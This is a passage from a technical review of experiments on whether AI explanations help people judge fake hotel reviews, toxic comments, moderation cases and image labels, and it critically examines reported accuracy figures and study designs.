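In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, but the groups got different help while judging reviews. One group got none. Another saw the ten most important words in shades of blue, which didn't show whether a word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review. A third saw them in red and green, which showed this. The other three groups saw the red and green words and the AI's label. Two of these could also open the list of rules, and one of those two also read that the AI was about 86% accurate.

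Blue highlights made no detectable difference (p = 0.67). Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the label, the rules and the accuracy statement did not significantly improve it further. For Lai and colleagues, the main benefit of the tutorials is that people can do about as well with coloured words as with the AI's label, and so keep more control over the decision.

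But the colours nearly reveal the classifier's label, which is why Lai and Tan had used only one colour. If a review has seven red words and three green ones, the classifier will usually label it fake, so a participant can guess the label by counting colours, without knowing anything about fake reviews.

The blue highlights are a better test of what people learned. Someone who remembers that "Chicago" suggests a fake review and "bathroom" a genuine one could use the highlights to find such words quickly. The highlights didn't help, perhaps because people had learned too few of these associations, or because they could spot the words they knew without highlights.

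The best accuracy, somewhat above 70%, was no real improvement on the 2019 experiment, in which people with a label and a heatmap scored 72.5% after only three practice reviews. This is only weak evidence that tutorials add nothing once people have help on the screen, because participants were recruited and randomised separately for the two experiments, and the later one paid a larger bonus for correct answers. The later experiment can't show whether tutorials help by itself either, because it had no untrained group.

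Of the 320 people who saw red and green highlights, 26 (8.1%) beat the classifier on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but luck could explain it. If everyone were right 70% of the time and the AI 86%, with independent errors, about 7% of people would beat the AI on 20 reviews by chance.

### Why a simpler model's highlights helped more

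The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that uses the context of each word. BERT was right on 90.9% of the test reviews and made a third fewer errors than the linear classifier. Participants didn't see either model's labels, so BERT could help them only through the words it highlighted.

A linear classifier's weights serve as its explanation, but BERT has no such weights, so Lai and colleagues used two other methods. When BERT processes a text, each position takes in information from the others, and attention values measure how much it takes from each. One method highlighted the words with the highest attention values from the first position in BERT's last layer. These values lie between 0 and 1 and don't show which label a word supports, so the highlights had one colour.

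The other method was LIME, which Schemmer and colleagues also used. Without looking inside the model, LIME deletes different words from the review, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes. The linear model's weights can be positive or negative, so LIME can highlight words in red and green to show which answer they favor. But the highlights only approximate how BERT behaves on that review and very similar ones.

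For each of the three kinds of highlight, one group first studied ten spaced-repetition examples with those highlights, and another had no training. The linear classifier's highlights led to the most accurate judgements, followed by BERT with LIME and then BERT with attention (p < 0.001 for each difference). Training improved accuracy with every kind of highlight, to about 70% in the best case. Since the untrained groups saw the same highlights, this is the best evidence that tutorials add to the benefit of on-screen help, although some of the gain may have come from practice at reading the colours.

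The poor result for attention is weak evidence about BERT, because it used single-colour highlights, which had already failed to help in the second experiment. It is fairer to compare the linear classifier to BERT with LIME, since both used red and green.

The linear classifier may have an advantage because its cues are easier to learn. "Chicago" has the same weight in every review, so what people learn about it from one example applies to later reviews. BERT can treat the same word differently in different sentences. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) also found, in analyses of several classifiers, that BERT's important words were generally more varied than a linear classifier's, so ten examples would cover fewer of them.

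The colours could also account for the difference. A linear classifier's red and green words are parts of the sum that determines its answer, while LIME's colours are based on estimates of each word's influence, so counting colours should reveal the linear classifier's answer more reliably. Researchers could separate these two possible causes by training people on each model's examples and then testing them without highlights. Lai and colleagues did this only for the linear classifier.

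### Giving reasons, and moving to unfamiliar cases

Participants in all of these studies wanted to know why the words mattered. To find possible reasons, Qu, Guo and Wang gave language models 30 predictive words and asked for the underlying patterns. One suggested pattern, for "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium", was that fake reviews rely on generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Qu and colleagues report a study of 220 people in which participants who read such patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without an AI than those who saw only the words.

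A language model can invent convincing reasons for patterns that don't hold, so Qu and colleagues also tested the patterns on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews scored 74.0% on this new set using words alone and 77.9% using words and patterns. "Chicago" is no longer a useful sign in those cities, but their own names are among the strongest signs of a fake. Knowing the reason behind the "Chicago" cue, rather than just the word, could therefore help someone spot fakes there.

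However, crowd workers also wrote the fake reviews for the new cities. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) notes that such writers have typically never been to the hotel. A hotel manager who fakes a review knows the hotel, so these lessons may not help people spot that kind of fake.

Lai and colleagues also hoped that people who understood a cue would notice when it stopped working. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on cases unlike those the AI had learned from, though not with hotel reviews. In two of their three tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The AI had learned only from defendants aged about 25 and over, and its accuracy was about 10 points lower on younger ones. Participants studied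 up to six examples and then judged defendants from both age groups with the AI's help. Their accuracy was closer to the AI's on the younger defendants than on the older ones, and occasionally slightly higher than the AI's.

This doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, people who follow 80% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, score 8 points below an AI that is 70% accurate but only 4 points below one that is 60% accurate. The gap shrinks even though they show no skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants followed wrong predictions less often for the younger defendants, but they also followed the AI less often overall.

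Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change. These participants more often found the AI's help useful, but they were no more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

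## Judging and moderating toxic comments

People are better able to check an AI's explanation of why a comment is toxic than of why a hotel review is fake. Whether a review is genuine is a question of fact that most people can't answer, but toxicity depends on how people react to a comment, and most people already have some sense of that. If an AI calls a comment toxic and highlights the word "idiot", a reader can see whether the word is an insult or a joke between friends.

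### Predicting how many people will object

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether explanations help people use AI advice on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People disagree about which comments are toxic, so the researchers asked crowd workers to predict what share of other people would call a comment toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A yes-or-no question would have been easier and left less room for explanations to help.

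The correct answers came from 108 other workers, who rated comments on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Each of the 96 comments got 54 ratings, and the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic options determined its band.

The AI consists of two neural networks. One selects words from the comment, and the other receives only those words and predicts the share of people who will object. Training rewards accurate predictions and short selections, and penalises the selecting network if the words it leaves out look toxic. The prediction therefore uses only the highlighted words, whereas a method like LIME only estimates which words mattered. However, this design also means that the AI usually highlights nothing when it predicts that few people will object.

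On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the AI picks the right band 86% of the time. Carton and colleagues chose a much harder mix. For each band, they took equal numbers of comments that the AI had placed correctly and incorrectly according to existing ratings. When they collected new ratings, the AI's accuracy on these comments fell from 50% to 37.5%. The existing labels were based on as few as ten votes per comment, so one or two different votes could move a comment to another band, which probably explains much of the drop.

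They included this many AI errors so that an explanation couldn't raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree, as it could in Lai and Tan's experiment. People were right 54.4% of the time on their own, so following the AI more often should make them less accurate.

The experiment had 480 workers, 80 in each of six groups. Each worker judged 48 comments for $1.25 plus 5 cents per correct answer. The instructions warned them that the AI was "not entirely reliable". Three groups saw a prediction with highlights. The full version marked every word the AI had used, and the partial version marked only the most telling passage. The keyword version marked words that a simpler classifier treats as toxic in any context.

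| What participants saw | Correct band | Agreement with the AI | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
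| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

### What highlights changed

None of the five kinds of help improved accuracy. Seeing the prediction made people agree with the AI about 10 percentage points more often, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The increase in agreement is what we would see if people had switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Switching in those cases at random would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so people were at best slightly selective. Carton and colleagues conclude that people rejected good advice as readily as bad.

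Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither accuracy nor agreement. The researchers had recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, so the true effect on accuracy could be up to about 3.5 points in either direction. The result for agreement is more surprising, because highlights had raised it with hotel reviews. Perhaps highlighting is less persuasive when people can judge the highlighted words for themselves, or perhaps the warning about reliability made them cautious.

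Highlights without a prediction changed the kind of mistakes people made. People placed 35.3% of comments in too low a band, up from 27.6% with no help (p = 0.004), and placed fewer in too high a band (p = 0.03), because they had come to expect fewer objections. They weren't just inferring the AI's answer from the highlights, since their agreement with it hardly changed.

Carton and colleagues propose that people question highlighted evidence but not its absence. When the AI predicts that a comment is toxic, readers can look at the highlighted words and decide that they aren't so bad. When it predicts that a comment is harmless, readers have no highlights to question. For example, the AI may highlight nothing in "another masterpiece from our resident genius". To catch the mistake, a reader would have to search the plain text for an insult that the display suggests isn't there. Consistent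 with this explanation, highlights lowered people's agreement with toxic predictions and raised it with nontoxic ones. But when people could already see the prediction, adding highlights raised the share of comments judged less toxic than they were by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The evidence for the explanation is therefore strongest when highlights are shown without the prediction.

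The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed people down from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights cut the time to 9.95 seconds, which matters for a moderator with thousands of comments to read. But people may have saved time by skimming the text the AI hadn't highlighted, which is where any toxicity it missed would be.

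The keyword highlights did about as well as the full ones, although they ignored context and sometimes didn't fit the prediction. This might mean crude highlighting is good enough, but the experiment was not a sensitive comparison, because the AI predicted that about half the comments were nontoxic, and all three versions showed little or no highlighting for those.

The participants were also untrained. They judged comments without context, and their judgments were compared with other people's opinions. Moderators, by contrast, apply written rules, usually after someone has reported the comment. An AI that is right 37.5% of the time may also make people more sceptical than an AI they would use at work.

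### Spelling out what a post implies

Carton and colleagues suspect that highlights failed because the hard part is predicting how people will take offensive words, not finding them. Highlighting is even less useful when a prejudiced post contains no offensive words to mark.

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tried explanations that state a post's implication outright. For a toxic post, the explanation identifies the group the post targets and the stereotype it implies. For a harmless post that looks toxic, it gives the reason the post is acceptable, for example that it uses profanity without prejudice. Highlighting the swear word in "This is fucking annoying because it keeps raining" would make the post look worse, whereas the written explanation shows why it is fine.

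The researchers had 454 Mechanical Turk workers act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic and ten that only looked toxic. For the 20 hard posts, they chose ones that a classifier had got wrong and whose correct label they could agree on. One group of workers saw only the posts, and another also saw the name of the targeted group. The other two groups saw full explanations, written by the researchers for one group and by GPT-3.5, a language model, for the other.

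On the subtly toxic posts, machine-written explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and expert-written ones by 7.2. Each person judged ten such posts, so 7.2 points is less than one extra correct answer. The paper's figures are not quite consistent. These gains imply a gap of 4.8 points between the two groups, but a table gives their accuracies as 56.4% and 64.1%, a gap of 7.7 points. On the posts that only looked toxic, expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points.

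The effect was much larger for some posts. For example, 60.3% of the unaided group failed to flag a post containing a stereotype about transgender people, and both kinds of explanation raised the share who flagged it by about 20 percentage points. Someone who doesn't know a stereotype can't recognise it from a highlighted word, but can understand a sentence that states it.

These explanations also reveal a verdict, because a sentence that names a stereotype implies that the post is toxic. Zhang and colleagues had no group that saw only a label, so part of the gain could come from the verdict. The group that saw only the name of the target comes close to such a comparison. For harmless posts the target was "N/A", which would also reveal the verdict, yet this group was no more accurate than people without help. This suggests that the sentence about the stereotype matters.

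Another problem with the expert-written explanations is that the researchers who wrote them had also screened out posts they considered mislabelled, so participants were reading the opinions of the people who had settled the answers. Anyone who believed every explanation would have scored 100%, but the participants who read them scored 80.4% overall and 64.1% on the subtly toxic posts. They evidently often disagreed with the researchers, even after reading their reasons. More liberal participants were also more accurate than more conservative ones, as we would expect if "accuracy" partly measures whether someone shares the researchers' idea of prejudice.

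People took longer to judge posts when they had explanations, with a median of about 15 seconds per post for either kind of full explanation and 10.6 seconds without help. Reading can't account for all of the increase, since people who saw only the one- or two-word name of the targeted group took 14.6 seconds. More of them also found the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% with full explanations), presumably because they had to work out for themselves how the post related to the group.

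GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly, and its errors misled people. On one post that it described as harmless, 39.8% of participants who saw the explanation answered correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who did not. The 2.4-point average gain therefore combines larger gains on some posts with losses on others. A better language model would make fewer errors, but people would not necessarily be better at noticing the ones that remain.

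### Arguments for either verdict

Researchers can measure the danger of wrong explanations more easily if they produce them on purpose. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, an earlier model, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. They then had 2,400 people rate how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5, with or without these explanations.

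Without an explanation, tweets labelled as not hateful scored 3.16 on average, and those labelled as hateful scored 3.96. An argument that a tweet was hateful raised the average for the not-hateful tweets to 3.64. An argument that a tweet was not hateful lowered the average to 2.73 for the not-hateful tweets and 3.57 for the hateful ones. A one-paragraph argument for the wrong verdict therefore moved the average score by 0.4 to 0.5 points, compared with a gap of 0.8 points between the two kinds of tweet.

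Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into majority verdicts and report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure is harder to interpret. Each verdict came from three people, and different people rated the tweets in each round, so some verdicts would have changed even without explanations. A second unaided round would have shown how many. Wang and colleagues also counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the unaided raters' verdict, which was not necessarily right.

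Fluency is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations that newer language models had written for posts flagged as hate speech. When the system had misclassified a post, the annotators rated the explanation's content lower but could still find its fluency acceptable. They also said that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. The annotators' job was to assess the explanations, and a moderator busy judging posts may be less critical of them.

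One remedy is to show the arguments for both verdicts. When Wang and colleagues did this, the average ratings were almost identical to those without explanations (3.14 and 3.97). This prevented the harm, but there was no sign that the arguments helped people tell hateful tweets from harmless ones. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides misled people less often than short ones, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who got them never scrolled down to read them in full.

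A later experiment tested a similar idea on a task with clearer answers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content to a platform have to explain why it is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a copy of such a form and recruited 450 people in Germany. Each person read 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the provision of German law that those two broke. A third of participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision, already selected, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected.

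Each person with an AI got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. When the advice was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion picked the correct provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments for and against. When it was right, people who saw the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, but that difference could be chance. If we take these figures at face value, showing arguments for and against leads to more correct reports unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

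The benefit was largest when the AI's error was plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. When the wrong provision was unrelated to the post, people with the single suggestion often noticed the error too. This matters because a good classifier's errors are more likely to be plausible.

The comparison can't show that the arguments themselves made the difference. Selecting a provision in advance strongly nudges people towards it, and removing the preselection alone might have helped just as much. The AI's error was also milder in the group that saw arguments, where the AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision instead of selecting it. To tell how much the reason contributed, Sekwenz and colleagues would have needed a group that saw a suggested provision without a reason.

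The arguments increased the median time people took from about 204 seconds to 236 when the AI was right. They did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, which raters judged about equally good in all three groups.

### Pointing out what earlier raters missed

An explanation can also point to evidence without defending a verdict. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify what someone's earlier judgement might have overlooked. The training rewards the model only for points that improve on that judgement, so it gets no reward for repeating what is already obvious.

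In a test of the trained model, 232 people judged whether the last reply in a conversation with a chatbot was toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large pool of raters, and participants always saw how one demographic group within that pool had judged the conversation. They got no further help on seven conversations and saw an AI's label on another seven. On seven more, they saw the model's hints, each of which named a pattern such as "promotes violence", quoted a short excerpt and added a one-sentence explanation. On the remaining seven, they saw features from a system that ignores the group's judgement.

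| Additional help | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% |
| AI's label only | 48.2% |
| Features chosen without regard to the earlier judgement | 48.0% |
| Hints about what the earlier judgement missed | 60.9% |

This is the largest gain from text in any of these experiments. The study also included a label-only comparison, which *BIASX* lacked. The label alone didn't help people, so the gain must have come from the pattern, the excerpt or the sentence.

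The low scores in the other three conditions are strange, though. Across the whole dataset, the demographic group's judgement matches the majority's about 85% of the time. If it did so for the conversations in the experiment, people could have scored far above 60.9% by copying it. Instead they did no better than chance, so they must have given little weight to either that judgement or the AI's label. The hints may have worked because they led people to take some advice, which would raise accuracy if the advice was mostly good. To rule that out, Guo and colleagues would need to compare people's answers after correct and misleading hints.

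### Professional moderators

Professional moderators know the rules and have seen thousands of bad posts, so they have less to learn from an explanation, but one might still help them work faster. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new to the job.

Each moderator judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. In one block, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked parts of the post and, unlike plain highlights, showed each part's role. In a post that compares immigrants to parasites, for example, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and another the comparison as dehumanising.

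The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time (p < 0.001), which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The policy text saved no time, which is not surprising, since most moderators already know the policy. In a survey afterward, 80% said they had looked at this text only when in doubt, and another 12% had ignored it. Most moderators (84%) preferred the tags.

Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with the tags, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. All three slower moderators had started with the tagged block. They may have been slow at first because the posts came from a public dataset and differed from what they usually see.

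Neither kind of explanation measurably changed accuracy. A small sample is an unlikely reason, since each block produced about 20,000 judgements. Calabrese and colleagues also planted errors in each block. 10% of the posts broke no rule but were presented as violations, and another 10% were real violations with a wrong explanation. Each kind of error accounts for about 2,000 judgements per block, enough to detect a change in accuracy of roughly 2.5 percentage points if we treat the judgements as independent. So these moderators seem to have resisted wrong explanations much better than the crowd workers in *BIASX* did.

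It isn't clear how much of this is due to expertise. The researchers instructed the moderators to judge the post and not the explanation. The explanations were also better than an AI would have produced at the time. People wrote the original tags because the best available model was not accurate enough, and the researchers edited the planted errors to make them less obvious. A less reliable AI might mislead moderators more often, or they might learn to ignore it and lose the time savings.

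In a Google pilot on real moderation work, described in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a language model gave raters a verdict and the keywords behind it for content that users had reported. The share of harmful content that raters caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of flagged content that was harmful rose by 11 points, both statistically significant increases. Because raters got the verdict and the keywords together, we can't tell from the pilot whether the keywords helped.

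### Rules for when the AI may act alone

Large platforms receive more comments than people can read, even with a faster display. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) therefore moved the human decision earlier. A person looks at how the AI behaves on a sample of comments and writes rules for when to trust it. The AI then acts without supervision on the comments those rules cover.

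The rules in their experiment were keywords. If someone picks "you", the system reports comments that contain the word and that the AI predicts are toxic. This works well on Wikipedia comments because the AI is good at detecting when "you" is part of a personal attack. Without the AI's prediction, the keyword would be useless because it would report half of all conversations. Reddit moderators already write keyword filters with AutoModerator, so the task would be familiar to them.

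The 240 Mechanical Turk workers could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. They had to submit at least ten rules. They earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones. One group wrote plain filters with no AI. The second group saw the AI's label on each comment, and the third also saw highlights of the words the AI had used. The fourth group saw all of this and a list of the 15 words that the AI relied on most often.

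Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the AI was trained on, and the other half with Reddit comments, which were new to it. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Lai and colleagues focused on precision because false reports waste moderators' time. They had earlier tried a version of their AI on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments.

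Participants' rules made the AI more precise than it was on its own for both kinds of comments. On Wikipedia comments, the combination also beat the plain filters. This is a form of complementary performance, which experiments on single decisions rarely achieve. But precision is easier to improve than accuracy, because a rule that covers only the most blatant comments has high precision even though it ignores the rest.

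On Reddit comments, combining filters with the AI's predictions worked no better than using filters alone. The AI was much weaker on these comments, and a few slurs identified toxic ones so reliably that its predictions added little. People who write rules can exclude the cases a weak AI handles worst, but they can't improve its predictions on the rest.

Explanations did not improve precision on either kind of comment. They did make people faster, and those with the list of 15 words wrote significantly more rules per minute than those who saw only labels. People with the list often took their rules straight from it. The list showed the words the AI used most often, but on Reddit many of those words made poor rules. The combined precision of each person's rules on Reddit was significantly lower with the list than with labels alone (p = 0.028) or with plain filters (p = 0.004).

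Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common but imprecise words, and give one frequent swear word as an example. But 58.6% of people chose that word in both this group and the label-only group, so it can't explain the difference between them. Other words on the list may explain it. With about 30 people per group and little more than ten rules each, a few popular choices can shift the result.

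Explanations might be more useful here if they showed where the AI is reliable. A list of the words for which its predictions are most often correct would help people find good rules, although computing the list requires labelled comments.

A system can also choose which cases to send to people. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three copies of the language model GPT-4o judged 171 Korean posts, and people judged only the 28 on which the copies disagreed. People were right on 75% of those 28 posts, compared with 43% for GPT-4o alone. Across all the posts, the system was right 78% of the time, up from 71% for GPT-4o alone. But all three copies agreed on the wrong answer for 31 of the other 143 posts, so no person reviewed them.

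## Checking an AI's labels for everyday objects and dog breeds

Highlights may affect judgments of toxic comments and hotel reviews differently because readers know more about insults than about fake reviews, but those experiments also differ in many other ways. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same accept-or-reject experiment on two sets of photos, with the same classifier and kinds of explanation. One set shows everyday objects and animals, most of which people can name themselves, and the other shows dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart.

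The everyday photos come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, roughly half of which are man-made objects. The dog photos come from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. All 120 are also ImageNet categories, so one neural network, ResNet-34, could label both sets.

### How the explanations work

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, uses information from inside the classifier. An image classifier of this type passes a photo through many layers, and the later layers produce stacks of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where the network has detected a certain pattern, for example something like a pointed ear. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last of these layers and works out how much each one matters for the label. It does this by calculating how much the label's score would change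 if the value in each cell of the map rose slightly, and averaging over the cells:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here y is the score for the label, A^k_ij is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one map responds to pointed ears and another to grass, and only the ears raise the score for "malamute". The ear map then gets a large weight, the grass map gets a weight near zero, and the heatmap is bright at the ears. The heatmap starts as a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in the original paper), which the program enlarges to the size of the photo, so the shading is blurry. Adding the weighted maps together also merges all the patterns into one patch of colour.

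Extremal perturbation, the other heatmap method, looks for the region of a photo, limited to a set size such as 5%, that gives the label the highest score when the rest is blurred. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for that region by starting with the whole photo and adjusting a mask in 1,600 small steps. The mask has to be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that trigger the network without showing what it normally responds to. In one photo of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the photo and added up the four masks, so the brightest parts are those kept even at the smallest sizes. The resulting heatmap usually highlights a smaller area than Grad-CAM's.

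The placebo heatmaps, which don't depend on the classifier, come from PoolNet, a program described in *A Simple Pooling-Based Design for Real-Time Salient Object Detection* (2019). They control for other benefits of shading, such as drawing people's attention to an animal in a cluttered scene. This control is needed because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce heatmaps that don't depend on the classifier, although Grad-CAM passed a test for this.

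The example-based explanation shows the three training photos closest to the new photo, chosen from the class that the AI picked. The AI's last layer that produces feature maps turns each photo into a long list of numbers, and photos with similar content get similar lists. The program measures closeness by the distance between these lists. This comparison plays no part in the AI's decision, unlike in the patch-matching classifiers that *HIVE* tested.

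### Choosing the photos

The analysis covers 320 people from Prolific, 161 in the everyday-objects experiment and 159 in the dog experiment. Each kind of help had a group of 30 to 35 people. Participants got feedback on five practice questions but not on the test questions.

Before each question, even the label-only group saw the three sample photos, a random selection from the class that the AI had chosen. So people could learn what a lorikeet looks like without the nearest images. The nearest images added examples similar to the photo in question.

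Each experiment used 450 photos: 150 with a correct label, 150 with a wrong one and 150 adversarial images, which were altered to fool the classifier. The researchers changed each adversarial image in 40 steps, shifting no colour value by more than about 6% of its range, until the classifier mislabelled it. They did not tell participants that some photos were altered. They also removed 71 dog photos that the classifier had put in a non-dog category, since people can see that those labels are wrong without an explanation.

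They also balanced the unaltered photos by how misleading the confidence score was. "Easy" photos had a correct label with at least 80% confidence or a wrong label with less than 30%. "Hard" photos had a wrong label with at least 80% confidence or a correct label with less than 30%. "Medium" photos had a confidence between 40% and 60%. Each level had 50 correct and 50 wrong labels, so across the unaltered photos the confidence score was little help in judging whether a label was right. In ordinary use the score is a good guide, because easy photos are about ten times as common as hard ones.

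### Accuracy over all the photos

| What participants saw with the label and confidence score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Classifier-independent heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people with the nearest images were the most accurate, and the difference was significant against Grad-CAM and the classifier-independent heatmap (p < 0.035). Nguyen and colleagues report no significant difference from the label-only group, which is the more important comparison. Their averages imply a gain of 3.6 points over that group, with a standard error of about 1.8, which is on the borderline of significance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three heatmaps, so there is no sign that information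 about the classifier made a heatmap more useful.

On dogs, both extremal perturbation and the nearest images made people significantly less accurate than the label-only group (p < 0.024). This evidence is not very strong either, because the drops of 5.0 and 4.5 points are each less than two standard errors. They are significant in a test that compares people's ranks instead of their average scores.

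All the dog groups did badly. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored 67%, more than any group achieved. Participants had no way of knowing the AI was wrong so often, and most people would expect a robot that recognises dogs to be right more than a third of the time.

The next table separates correct labels from wrong ones for the unaltered photos. As before, a is the share of correct labels that people accepted, and b is the share of wrong labels that they accepted.

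| Explanation | Objects: a | Objects: b | Dogs: a | Dogs: b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Classifier-independent heatmap | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Nearest images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

With everyday objects, showing people the nearest images raised acceptance of correct labels and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. With dogs, it raised acceptance of correct labels by about 4 points and of wrong labels by about 9, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 17 points to 13. Extremal perturbation had almost the same effect. Both explanations made people more willing to accept a breed label but no better at judging whether it was correct.

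The contrast was similar for the altered photos. On everyday objects, people shown the nearest images rejected 75% of the wrong labels, about 4 points more than the label-only group. On dogs, the published averages imply that people shown the nearest images rejected about 58% and the label-only group about 68%.

### Accuracy with the usual mix of photos

The averages over all the photos show how well people do when most of the AI's labels are wrong and its confidence score is often misleading. That mix is right for studying how people handle the AI's errors. But someone deciding whether to add explanations to a photo-labelling app would want to know how often users will be right on ordinary photos, most of which the AI labels correctly.

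To estimate this, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the unaltered photos into six bins (easy, medium and hard, each with correct and wrong labels) and weighted each bin by how common it is in the full collection:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of photos in the bin) × (people's accuracy in the bin)

They left out the adversarial images, which have no natural frequency. For the AI alone, they used the version that rejects labels below a confidence threshold.

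On everyday objects, the AI alone scored 80.8% and the label-only group scored 84.8%. Heatmaps raised accuracy to as much as 88.8%, and the nearest images also added about 4 points. On dogs, the AI alone scored 81.1%, while the label-only and heatmap groups averaged about 76.5%. People with the nearest images scored 82.9%, making this the best explanation for dogs, although it had earlier been among the worst.

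This reversal comes from one bin, the photos with a correct label and a confidence of at least 80%, which make up 70.9% of ordinary dog photos. People with the nearest images accepted 97.5% of these labels, compared with 86.7% in the label-only group. That difference adds 7.7 points (0.709 × 10.8) to their overall accuracy, which is more than their whole lead over the other groups' average. On wrong labels, they did worse than the label-only group at every level of difficulty. They rejected 56% of the easy ones (compared with 67% in the label-only group), 25% of the medium ones (compared with 33%) and 19% of the hard ones (compared with 26%).

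The nearest images therefore helped people confirm the AI's correct breed labels and also made them miss more of the wrong ones. That is worthwhile for someone sorting holiday photos, but not for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that heatmaps hurt performance on dogs, but they mean compared with the AI alone. Their figures for the separate bins imply that people with Grad-CAM were 2.5 to 4 points more accurate than the label-only group with the usual mix. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think Grad-CAM did harm.

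The comparison with the AI alone has a further problem. People never judged photos with a confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, which make up about a fifth of each collection, but the figures of 80.8% and 81.1% for the AI include them. The published tables make it possible to work out roughly how the AI would do on the same kinds of photo that people saw. Accepting labels above a threshold is right on every easy photo and wrong on every hard one, because that is how the researchers defined the levels. The tables imply that it is right on about 55% of the medium ones. Of the dog photos in the six bins, 74.1% are easy and 20.2% are medium, so the AI alone would score

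0.741 + 0.55 × 0.202 ≈ 85%

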